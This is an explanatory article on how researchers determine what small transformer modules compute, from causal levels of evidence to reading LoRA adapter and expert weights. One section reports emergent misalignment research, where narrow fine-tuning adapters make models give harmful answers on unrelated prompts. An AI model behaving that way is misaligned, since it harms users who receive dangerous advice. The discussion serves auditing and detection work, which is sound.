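# How to establish what a small learned module in a transformer computes, and what correlational evidence can show

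## What is a small learned module, and what would it mean to know what it computes?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts numbers called parameters, and a large transformer has billions of them. Some belong to small parts with a narrow function, such as a router that selects which block of parameters will process a token. Engineers also add small parts to a trained model, for instance to adapt it to a new task without retraining the rest. A small learned module is any trained part that has few parameters relative to its transformer and a definable input and output.

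Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and examines only pairs of inputs and outputs. Mechanistic work examines the parameters and the activations, which are the numbers that a particular input produces inside the network. Small modules are in some ways the easiest case for this work, but "knowing what a module computes" can refer to different claims that need very different evidence.

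### The transformer around the module

Every token position in a transformer has a vector of $d$ numbers that all layers share. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; each layer reads from it and adds a result to it. A layer has two sub-layers: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After $\ell$ layers the stream at a position holds

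$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, the vector with which the token enters the network. The formula leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector before a sub-layer reads it. Since layers only add, a contribution stays in the sum until a later layer writes something that cancels it.

Attention works through heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is

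$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one: scores of 2, 0 and 0 become about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The head then mixes the values in these proportions, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at position $t$. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves are separable. The match of query and key sets where information comes from, and the value and output matrices set what arrives.

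A language model writes one token at a time, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The keys and values of earlier tokens therefore stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache takes a lot of memory. A model with 32 layers and 8 sets of keys and values per layer, with each key and value 128 numbers long, stores $2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536$ numbers for every token.

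### Five modules

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. An *expert router* selects them. It multiplies the token's stream vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ with one row per expert, which gives one score (logit) per expert, $z = Wx$. A softmax turns the scores into weights, the router keeps the $k$ largest, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. Each row of $W$ is a direction in the stream, and an expert's score measures how far $x$ points along that expert's row.

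A *LoRA adapter* (for low-rank adaptation) leaves an existing weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the output becomes $Wx + BAx$. The matrix $A$ compresses $x$ to $r$ numbers, with $r$ often between 8 and 64, and $B$ expands them to the size of the output. The adapter receives the same input as the frozen matrix, and its output lies in a space of at most $r$ dimensions.

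A *trained KV prefix* is a set of keys and values for positions that no token occupied, so it has no input in the usual sense. Training adjusts these keys and values directly while the model stays frozen. The queries of real tokens are compared with both the trained keys and the keys of the text, and a single softmax over both determines how much each value contributes to the attention output. One version, the Cartridge, is a short prefix used in place of a long document.

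A *cache gate* limits the growth of the KV cache. In a simple design, it reads a token's stream vector $h$ and outputs $g = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The software deletes entries with a low $g$, so later tokens cannot attend to them.

The newest of the five is the *router over earlier layers*. An ordinary residual stream gives every earlier contribution a fixed weight of one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, argue that this makes the stream grow with depth and dilutes what each layer adds, and they replace the fixed sum with attention over the outputs of preceding layers. Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, writes the mechanism as

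$$\alpha_{t,i} = \text{softmax}_i\left(q_t \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(o_i)\right), \qquad h_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\, o_i .$$

Here $t$ indexes the points in the stack where a sub-layer reads the stream, and $o_i$ is the output of sub-layer $i$, with the embedding as $o_0$. RMSNorm rescales each output to a standard size so that a large vector does not get a high score from its size alone. Each read has its own learned query vector $q_t$, which is the same for every input, but the weights still vary from token to token because the outputs do. Each output serves as both the key used to compute its weight and the value that enters the mixture.

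A block version saves memory by adding up the outputs of several consecutive sub-layers and then weighting the sums. Kimi K3, a large model that uses this version, groups its 93 layers into 8 blocks, so each read weights at most 9 sources, according to Su. The company Moonshot released the model's parameters on 27 July 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The mixture-of-experts model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses blocks of eight sub-layers and also has expert routers, so each token passes through two kinds of learned choice.

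The parameter counts are easy to work out for an imagined model with 32 layers, a stream of width $d = 4{,}096$, and 8 sets of keys and values per layer, each of width 128.

| Module | What sets the count | Count in the imagined model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert router | $d$ per expert | 262,144 per layer with 64 experts |
| LoRA adapter | $r \times$ (input width + output width) | 131,072 at $r = 16$, for a matrix of 16.8 million |
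| Trained KV prefix | one key and one value per position, set and layer | 33.6 million for 512 positions |
| Cache gate | $d + 1$ per set of keys and values | 32,776 per layer |
| Router over earlier layers | $d$ per read | 4,096 per read, 262,144 in all |

Even the prefix, by far the largest, is only about half a percent of a 7-billion-parameter model. Published depth routers are also small. Kimi K3 has 186 active queries of width 7,168, or about 1.3 million numbers. *Role-Decoupled Attention Residuals* (2026) gives attention's values their own route, separate from the one that feeds queries and keys. The extra queries add 9,216 parameters, or 0.0077% of a 120-million-parameter model.

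### Why smallness helps, and where the help ends

A researcher can print every weight of a cache gate, record every vector that enters it and every number that leaves it, and replace the output with any other value it could have taken. None of this is practical for a whole transformer. Retraining the module also takes little compute, so the researcher can repeat it from several random starts and check whether the same pattern returns. The depth router is even easier to inspect because its output is a short list of weights over named sources. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, calls it a tempting target because these weights are visible as the model runs, whereas in an ordinary transformer researchers have to infer how information from different layers combines.

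The difficulty is in interpreting the gate's input, the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues point out has no privileged basis. If we rotate all its vectors, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it in the same way, the model behaves exactly as before. (They set aside normalisation, most of which folds into neighbouring matrices.) For the cache gate, $w \cdot h = (Rw) \cdot (Rh)$ for every rotation $R$, so an equivalent model can have completely different values for the 4,096 entries of $w$. The entries therefore have no meaning individually. Instead, $w$ gets its meaning from its angles to the directions in which earlier layers write, and those layers belong to the large model.

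Those layers also write a lot to the stream. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. Many researchers suspect that models use superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are only nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. If it is true, a gate that responds to one feature will also respond slightly to many others.

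The output side has the same problem. The label "expert 17" means nothing apart from that expert's weights, since renumbering the experts and reordering the rows of $W$ to match does not change the model. A gate value of 0.9 means that a cache entry stays, but this matters only if an attention head later reads the entry.

Even the boundary of a module can be a matter of choice. The depth router in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* has a learned scale for each coordinate inside its normalisation step. When the router computes a score, this scale multiplies the query coordinate by coordinate, so only their product affects the routing. Many different pairs of query and scale give the same router, so the query alone does not determine what the router computes.

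### Five claims about one gate

Suppose a researcher adds a cache gate to layer 12 of a language model and trains it under a fixed memory budget with room for one entry in four. After training, the gate's values are high inside program code. The gate and the numbers that follow are invented.

The weakest claim she can make is that the gate's activity correlates with a property P, here "this token is part of program code". On her sample of texts, the average gate value is 0.85 in code and 0.20 in prose. But code also has more brackets, more indentation and more rare strings that recur, and a gate that responded to any one of these would produce similar averages.

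Averages are also a poor guide to single tokens, because the two groups may overlap widely. To claim that P *can be decoded*, she trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the gate value whether a token is code, and tests it on held-out texts. It is right 94% of the time. She might instead train the probe on the whole vector $h$ that the gate reads, and reach 99%, but this higher figure is weaker evidence about the gate. The gate depends on $h$ only through the single number $w \cdot h$, so anything in $h$ at right angles to $w$ has no effect on its output. The 99% therefore reflects information that the layers below have made available, and the gate may use none of it. The 94% is evidence about the gate itself, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the model uses the distinction.

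For *reliance* she has to name a behaviour and then interfere with it. Let the behaviour be this: the model completes a function call with a variable name that the file defined 3,000 tokens earlier. A behaviour relies on a component if it fails without the component. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey that organises interpretability around causal mediation, write the size of such an effect as

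$$\text{IE} = m(V = v \mid X = x) - m(\text{do}(V = v') \mid X = x).$$

IE is the indirect effect, $m$ is a score for the output, $x$ is the input, $v$ is the value that the component $V$ takes without intervention, and $v'$ is a value that the experimenter imposes. The word "do" means that the experimenter sets the value. If $m$ is the log-probability of the right name, and it falls from −0.4 to −3.1 when the experimenter forces the gate to 0 on code tokens, the indirect effect is 2.7.

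This large effect is easy to misread, because forcing the gate to 0 deletes the entries, so later tokens cannot use them. She now forces the gate to 1 on every token. The cache outgrows its budget, but the right name comes out, so the behaviour relies on the entries. To test whether it relies on the gate's *selection* under the tight budget, she can keep a random quarter of the entries and check the name again. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement value $v'$ strongly affects which components appear influential. Zero, an average over many inputs, a value from another input and added noise are all common choices, but each is a different operation.

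A component is *sufficient* for a behaviour if supplying it produces the behaviour. To test this, she reverses the experiment. She starts with the random quarter, where the model gets the name wrong, then restores the trained gate's selection and checks whether the right name returns. Sufficient here means sufficient given the rest of the model, including the attention head that copies the name.

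A component can be sufficient for a behaviour without the model relying on it. If a gate at layer 20 keeps the same names as the one at layer 12, the model can lose the selection at layer 12 without harm, even though restoring either selection alone is enough to produce the behaviour. A model can also rely on a component that is not sufficient alone, as when the behaviour needs two components and the experiment supplies only one. So although the five claims take progressively more work to establish, showing sufficiency does not establish reliance, and a careful study tests for both.

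The strongest claim is that the module *implements an algorithm A*. For the gate alone, this adds almost nothing to its formula, which already gives the algorithm: project $h$ onto $w$, add $b$, and squash the result. The claim is more informative when it covers the gate together with the layers below it. One candidate algorithm turns a flag on at the line that opens a code block and off at the line that closes it, and the gate keeps every token while the flag is on. Another counts the brackets and operators among the last twenty tokens and compares the count with a threshold. The two agree nearly everywhere on ordinary files but differ on a poem inside a code block, and only the first requires the model to represent something like a flag.

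To test for the internal difference, a researcher proposes which part of the stream holds the flag, copies that part from a run on text inside a code block into a run on prose, and checks whether the gate now keeps the entries that the flag algorithm would keep. This is an interchange intervention, and the share of such swaps that turn out as predicted is the interchange intervention accuracy. When a simpler algorithm passes such tests, researchers call it a causal abstraction of the model, though they disagree about how far a high score singles out one algorithm.

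### Three levels of evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *Association* questions ask whether A and B go together. *Intervention* questions ask whether changing A changes B. *Counterfactual* questions ask whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case that has already happened. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to interpretability and argues that evidence from one level does not justify claims at a higher one. In the paper's example, if activations at a layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable at that layer. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result establishes which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards.

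Correlation and decodability are claims of association. They require recorded runs with labels for P and, for decodability, a test on data outside the probe's training set. A larger sample or a better probe strengthens such a claim but doesn't make it causal, because nobody has changed anything in the model. The gate and the label might both depend on something else, such as the density of brackets.

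Claims about reliance and sufficiency, averaged over a set of prompts, are claims about interventions. To test them, the experimenter must impose a change and measure the behaviour with and without it. The results apply only to the kinds of change and prompt tested. A comparison change helps a good deal. If deleting an equal number of prose entries does the same damage as deleting the code entries, the effect has little to do with code.

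Reliance in a single case is harder to classify. Joshi and colleagues treat it as a counterfactual question ("on this prompt, would the output have differed without the component?") and argue that ablation and patching alone do not answer it. Pearl's method first infers the hidden circumstances behind the observed run, then imposes the change, and finally recomputes the outcome with those circumstances held constant. The first and last steps require a structural model, an explicit account of which variables exist, how they depend on one another and what stays the same.

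Some counterfactual questions about a transformer can be answered by rerunning it, but others call for a structural model. Mueller and colleagues treat a network's computation graph as its full causal graph, from input to output. Given the weights, the prompt and the random seed, no hidden circumstances are left to infer, so rerunning the prompt with a gate set to 0 shows what the model would have done on that prompt had the gate been 0. Researchers usually want to ask a different kind of question, such as whether the model would have reused the variable name if it had not *treated the passage as code*. No single place in the network is known to hold this property, and every way of removing it removes other things too. It is therefore fair to require a structural model for such questions, which a rerun does not provide.

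The evidence for the claim about an algorithm also comes from the level of intervention. Joshi and colleagues classify interchange interventions as tests of a regularity across pairs of inputs, not of a counterfactual about any single run. But the claim covers inputs that nobody ran and internal values that nobody set, so it needs further assumptions about which algorithms are candidates and which inputs count.

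These differences are easy to miss in ordinary wording. "The gate detects code" could describe the correlation or the algorithm, and verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" are just as ambiguous. In a pilot study that relied on language models for annotation, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports.

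## What can be read from the module's weights alone?

A module's weights can be inspected without running the model. If the weights alone showed what the module computes, a researcher would not have to choose and label texts, or worry that brackets and program code often appear in the same texts. How much can be learned from the weights depends on the module's structure, and the simplest case is a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

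### One direction in, one direction out

At rank 1 the matrix $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ is a single column $b$, so the adapter adds

$$BAx = (a \cdot x)\, b$$

to the output of the frozen matrix. The dot product $a \cdot x$ is one number per token, and it is the adapter's whole activity on that token. The vector $a$ determines what the adapter reads, and $b$ determines what it writes.

For example, if $a = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)$ and $b = (0, 0, 0.5, -1)$, the input $(3, 1, 5, 0)$ gives $a \cdot x = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$, so the adapter adds $2.6\,b = (0, 0, 1.3, -2.6)$. The input $(-4, 3, 2, 7)$ is longer, but $a \cdot x = -2.4 + 2.4 = 0$, so the adapter adds nothing. The input $(-1, -0.5, 0, 0)$ gives $a \cdot x = -1$, so the adapter adds $-b$. Because the adapter has no threshold, it opposes the outputs it otherwise promotes whenever $a \cdot x$ is negative.

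The size and sign of the scalar mean little on their own. If we double $a$ and halve $b$, or flip the sign of both, every scalar changes but the adapter's output stays the same.

### From a direction to a list of words

A common way to interpret $b$ is to project it onto the vocabulary. The last step of a language model multiplies the final stream vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $u_w$ for each token $w$. The dot product of the stream vector with $u_w$ is the token's logit, which the softmax turns into a probability. If an adapter adds $(a \cdot x)\,b$ to the stream and later layers don't change this addition, the logit of $w$ changes by roughly $(a \cdot x)(u_w \cdot b)$. Sorting the vocabulary by $u_w \cdot b$ therefore puts the tokens that $b$ promotes at the top and those it suppresses at the bottom.

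In the small example, a token with $u_w = (0, 1, 2, 0)$ has $u_w \cdot b = 1$, so the first input raises its logit by 2.6. For a token with $u_w = (1, 0, 0, 1)$, the same input lowers the logit by 2.6. Only differences between tokens' logit changes affect the output probabilities, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

All of this assumes that $b$ is a vector in the residual stream. Whether it is depends on which matrix the adapter modifies.

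| Adapted matrix | $a$ reads | $b$ writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key | the stream | a head's queries or keys, which set attention scores |
| Value | the stream | a head's values, which reach the stream through the output matrix |
| Attention output | the heads' mixed values | the stream |
| MLP up, MLP gate | the stream | the MLP's neurons |
| MLP down | the MLP's neurons | the stream |

Vocabulary projection is directly valid for the attention output and MLP down matrices. For a value adapter, one can first multiply $b$ by the head's output matrix. The projection usually can't be computed for the MLP's neurons, because their vector and the stream vector have different lengths. In many models, the concatenated queries of all heads are as long as the stream vector, so the multiplication runs without an error and returns a list of words, but the list is meaningless because the two sets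 of coordinates are unrelated. A query adapter changes where a token attends, while a key or value adapter changes what enters the KV cache, through which fine-tuned behaviour can reach later tokens.

The table also shows that no single adapted matrix both reads from the stream and writes to it. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, put adapters on the query, key, value and output matrices of the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-9B and recorded the stream with and without them. The paper equates the difference with $BAx$. But only the output adapter writes its $BAx$ to the stream. The other three act through attention, and the difference at a late layer also includes everything that intermediate layers did with earlier changes. The mean size of the difference grows about eighteenfold between layer 5 and layer 38, and the formula for one adapter doesn't show how much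 of that growth any one adapter caused.

### A reasoning adapter with 448 scalars

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used rank-1 adapters to make a fine-tuned model easier to study. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, with a rank-1 adapter on each of the seven matrices in every layer. Everything the adapters do at one token is described by 448 scalars, 192 in the MLPs and 256 in attention. The adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the base model.

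The adapters recovered most of what a full fine-tune gains. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, the base model scored 23%, the model with adapters 50% and the full fine-tune 60%, so the adapters recovered 73% of the gain. They recovered 86% on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 and 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The AIME figure is rough because it is based on only 30 problems, of which the model with adapters solved 8 more than the base model and the full fine-tune solved 11 more.

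Ward and colleagues used more than the weights to find out what the scalars responded to. They ran the model over the training texts, collected the 64 passages on which each scalar was most active, and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. One scalar responded to the word "Wait" and the punctuation around it, another to single-letter variables and exponents. The labelling model classified 22% of the scalars as having one clear meaning, about the same rate as for ordinary MLP neurons in the base model. The scalars responded more often than those neurons to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that guide reasoning. Ward and colleagues suspect that automatic labels often miss a direction's true role.

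They also set components to zero and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. MLP adapters mattered much more than attention adapters, and adapters on the gate matrix had the largest average effect. The model still beat the base model on the three benchmarks without its attention adapters, but without its MLP adapters it did badly on all three and scored below the base model on one. The attention adapters had trained alongside the MLP adapters, so their poor score without them doesn't show that attention adapters are useless in general.

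Vocabulary projection applies directly only to the attention output and MLP down adapters, which account for 128 of the 448 scalars. The gate adapters have the strongest average effect, but they write to neurons, so the method does not apply directly to them. The researchers also tried to steer the model by pushing activations along individual readable directions. They saw noticeable effects only at more than 50 times the normal size, at which point the model tended to backtrack and write "Wait", and they call the steering results inconclusive.

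### Adapters that make a model misbehave

Small adapters can change behaviour far outside their training data. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned on insecure code also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues later published LoRA adapters that cause the same effect, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. These adapters are a good test for weight-reading because an auditor would want to detect this effect from the weights.

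*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a weight-based measure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For prompts unrelated to the training data, a harmful answer was paired with a harmless one of similar length, and the margin was how much more probable the harmful one was under the model. The gradient of this margin is the direction in weight space that raises it fastest, and the measure is how closely an adapter's weight change aligns with that direction. The three published adapters aligned with it five to seven times less than the first training step on insecure code did, and less than a first step on ordinary, harmless chat. Ranking weight changes by this measure would have put the misaligned models at the safe end. The measure may have failed because the gradient describes small changes around the original weights, and a finished adapter is a large change.

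Activations were more informative than weights. Nadaf had the unmodified model read identical responses twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and used the differences in activations to define a small subspace of the residual stream. Removing that subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% at high strengths. Removing the subspace from the weight gradients instead had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%), and three ways of editing the weights after training also failed to remove the tendency to give misaligned answers.

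On this evidence, much of the misbehaviour comes from a structure that the large model already has, and the adapter makes the model use it. If so, the adapter's weights alone would show only how it makes the model use that structure. However, Nadaf studied a single model, and the successful removal during fine-tuning also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training data taught. Misbehaviour may therefore have fallen to zero partly because the fine-tuning failed to teach the model anything.

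### Reading experts and their router

An expert in a mixture-of-experts model can have the same readable structure, with the advantage that it both reads from and writes to the residual stream. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained small models of 76 to 84 million parameters, with 1,024 experts in each of 8 layers, on Wikipedia text. Each expert reads the stream along one direction, passes the resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and writes along another direction.

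Their router compresses a token's stream vector to 64 numbers, scales the result to length one, and compares it with a learned point, or centroid, for each expert. The experts with the closest centroids process the token. An ordinary linear router instead scores the experts directly from the stream.

To label the experts, Ternovtsii and Bilak projected the output vectors onto the vocabulary and read the top ten words. One expert's list included "before, after, prior, earlier", and another's included "London, Paris, Berlin, Rome". They judged by inspection that about 15% of the 8,192 experts had a single coherent theme and 65% had moderately mixed lists. The rest mostly handled frequent words and fragments, or turned one kind of content into another.

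They then tested the labels by intervening on the router. Moving a token's position towards the centroid of an expert for time words raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. These percentages are relative to the starting probability, so they are larger when it is small. On prompts that already suited the expert, the rise was 191%, from about 0.17 to 0.49. Blocking one expert for place names cut the probability of place names by 23%, while blocking a random expert had no effect.

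Blocking an expert is a more specific test than steering towards it, because adding a centroid to the token's position changes the token's similarity to every expert in the layer. Neighbouring experts may therefore contribute to the 321%. Ternovtsii and Bilak saw this kind of interference when they steered towards two experts in the same layer at once, and the gain for time words dropped from 567% to 41%. The most direct test of an output vector is to rewrite it. When they replaced the place-name expert's vector, the probability of place names fell by 46% on relevant prompts and stayed the same on control prompts.

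Two other labels failed the blocking test. Blocking the expert for number words or the expert for connectives such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected either one on the test prompts. Their output vectors may still promote those words when the router does select them, but the vectors don't show how often that happens.

Ternovtsii and Bilak claim that a reader can see the experts' specialisation directly in the centroid matrix, but the words in their labels come from the output vectors. The centroids lie in a learned 64-dimensional space that isn't tied to the vocabulary, so on their own they show only which experts are neighbours. Linear routers could be steered about as well as the geometric router. In the same comparison, raising one expert's score increased the probability of place names by up to 293% under a linear router, compared with 107% for time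 words under the geometric one. The categories differ, so these figures don't rank the two designs, but they show that steering doesn't depend on the geometry. The researchers found suitable experts for the linear router by running prompts through the model. In principle they could have projected those experts' output vectors instead, since that step doesn't use the router.

### More than one direction

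Most LoRA adapters have a rank well above 1. Their output is a sum of rank-1 pieces, $(a_1 \cdot x)\,b_1 + (a_2 \cdot x)\,b_2 + \dots$, and it is tempting to interpret each piece as above. But the pieces are not unique. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $R$,

$$(BR)(R^{-1}A) = B(RR^{-1})A = BA .$$

At rank 2, let

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

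The columns of $BR$ are $b_1$ and $b_1 + b_2$, and the rows of $R^{-1}A$ are $a_1 - a_2$ and $a_2$. Multiplying out,

$$((a_1 - a_2) \cdot x)\, b_1 + (a_2 \cdot x)(b_1 + b_2) = (a_1 \cdot x)\, b_1 + (a_2 \cdot x)\, b_2 .$$

Suppose $b_1$ promotes city names and $b_2$ promotes time words. The first description has a separate piece for each theme, while the second has a piece that promotes both. Training happens to stop at one of these descriptions, but the adapter behaves identically on every input under either, so no experiment on its behaviour could show that one is the true description.

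Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the product as

$$BA = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

The input directions $v_k$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions $u_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of each piece. Every pair of factors with the same product has the same SVD, apart from the signs of the vectors and cases where two singular values are equal. An input at right angles to all the $v_k$ produces no response from the adapter, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) points out for image generators.

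Han and colleagues tested how much a predictor can learn from this form. They trained many adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, then trained a second network to predict each adapter's score on a science quiz from its weights alone. On unseen adapters, the predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.99. A simple network that read the raw factors reached 0.72. Predicting which emotions had featured in an adapter's training data was much harder, with a score of 0.61 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. These are decodability results in which the cases are adapters instead of tokens. They show that the weights carry information about performance across a family of similarly trained adapters, but not how any one adapter achieves its score.

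The SVD is also a convention. It forces the pieces to be at right angles, but a model's features need not be, and if superposition is real, useful directions often won't be. The result also depends on where the researcher draws the module's boundary, as it did for the depth router's query. Counting the learned scale of the preceding normalisation step as part of the adapter generally changes the singular vectors.

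### Splitting a matrix by what its pieces do

A different way to choose the pieces is by their effect on the model's output. The interpretability company Goodfire takes this route in a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top ,$$

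where $V_c$ is the direction that the piece reads and $U_c$ the direction that it writes. Unlike the SVD, the sum may have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and they need not be at right angles. The pieces must add up to nearly the original matrix, and the method favours solutions in which any one input needs few of them.

A trained helper network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then weakens the pieces estimated to be unnecessary, both in random combinations and in combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible, and penalises any change in the output. It tests different combinations because two pieces might cancel each other out. Removing both would be harmless, but removing either alone would not, so the method should count both as necessary.

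In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the decomposition found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which 205 are needed for an average token. Bushnaq and colleagues report a prediction loss of 2.71 for the original model, 2.72 for the decomposed model with all pieces active, and 2.84 with random weakening. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training. Deliberately searching for a harmful combination is a harder test. After 20 search steps the output had moved moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. The helper network therefore still marks many pieces as unnecessary even though they matter in some combination.

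The method also gives a way to interpret query and key pieces, where vocabulary projection fails. Leaving aside a correction for the distance between tokens, one query piece and one key piece together add

$$(V_Q \cdot x_t)\,(U_Q \cdot U_K)\,(V_K \cdot x_s)$$

to the score with which position $t$ attends to position $s$. The middle factor depends on weights alone and shows whether the two pieces match. One query piece in the second layer responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. Its strongest matches are key pieces for "it" and "there", and it usually matters for the output only when one of those words came earlier, as in "there is". After "she" or "they" the piece still responds to the verb, but it mostly has no consequence. Interpreting its read direction alone would give "detects the verb to be", which overstates what it contributes. The middle factor isn't quite enough either, because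 the signs of the vectors are arbitrary. To tell whether a match raises or lowers attention, the researchers had to look up the typical sign of each piece's activation on real text.

As a practical test, they edited one piece by hand. This piece responds to the first character of an emoticon, and they replaced its write direction with the unembedding direction of the letter "o" so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects. A LoRA adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects on nearby tokens but more across the whole dataset, and one trained on 947 examples beat the manual edit on both counts. The decomposition thus let them predict the effect of a change to the weights, but the manual edit was not yet better than ordinary training. The pieces also do not come from the weights alone, because the helper network learns what is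 necessary from text.

### The inputs that the weights leave out

Interpreting any such adapter requires text as well as weights. Suppose a vector $a$ has a cosine of 0.5 with a feature that appears once in a million tokens and a cosine of 0.1 with an equally strong feature that appears in every third token. Judging by the angles, the adapter mainly detects the rare feature, but nearly all of its activity comes from the common one. $a$ and $b$ also don't show whether a component's scalar is about the same on every token, in which case the component adds a constant vector and detects nothing.

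Normalisation makes a module's effect depend on everything else in the stream. Before a query, key, value, up or gate matrix reads the stream, most models divide the vector by its root-mean-square size. The stream vector $(3, 1, 5, 0)$ has a size of 2.96, so the adapter from the first example, placed on such a matrix, gets a scalar of $2.6 / 2.96 = 0.88$. If another layer writes 10 into the fourth coordinate, which $a$ ignores, the size rises to 5.81 and the scalar falls to 0.45. The final normalisation before the unembedding rescales the stream in the same way, so a given $b$ moves the logits less when the rest of the stream is large. A vocabulary projection can therefore rank words but cannot give the size of the effect.

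Even a method designed to avoid training data needs ordinary inputs. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model by applying the SVD to the weight differences. It uses only the attention output and MLP down matrices, because these write to the residual stream, and keeps the top 20 output directions from each matrix. For each direction, the method records the lowest and highest cosine similarity seen so far on live inputs and flags any input outside that range as unusual. Early on, the range is narrow, so harmless inputs fall outside it. The paper proves that with $t$ directions the false-alarm rate after $n - 1$ ordinary inputs is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate of 1% only after about 256,000 inputs, although the actual rate can fall much sooner.

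## What do the inputs that activate a module reveal?

Researchers can work out from a module's weights how it would respond to any input, but they have to run the model on text to see which inputs the module receives. They record when the module is active across a large body of text, then read the passages that activate it most, train probes on the recorded vectors, or predict its activity from features that a separate network extracts. These methods observe the model without changing it, so their results are correlations.

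### The strongest examples

To describe the invented cache gate from earlier, which sits at layer 12 and keeps one entry in four, a researcher runs the model over 10 million tokens and records the gate's value at each. She sorts the tokens by that value, reads the top 50 in context and writes a description, such as "variable names in program code". Finally, she predicts the gate's value on new text from the description alone and counts the errors, a step that is easy to skip.

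The gate keeps about 2.5 million of those tokens, so the 50 examples are one in 50,000 of the tokens it keeps. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on explaining neurons in image models, criticises human evaluations because the images that activate a neuron most may not represent its overall behaviour. For a gate, the order of the top examples also has almost no consequence, because its function $\sigma$ flattens near 1 and values of 0.9998 and 0.9997 both mean "keep". It is better to sample tokens from the whole range of values, including tokens that the gate deletes.

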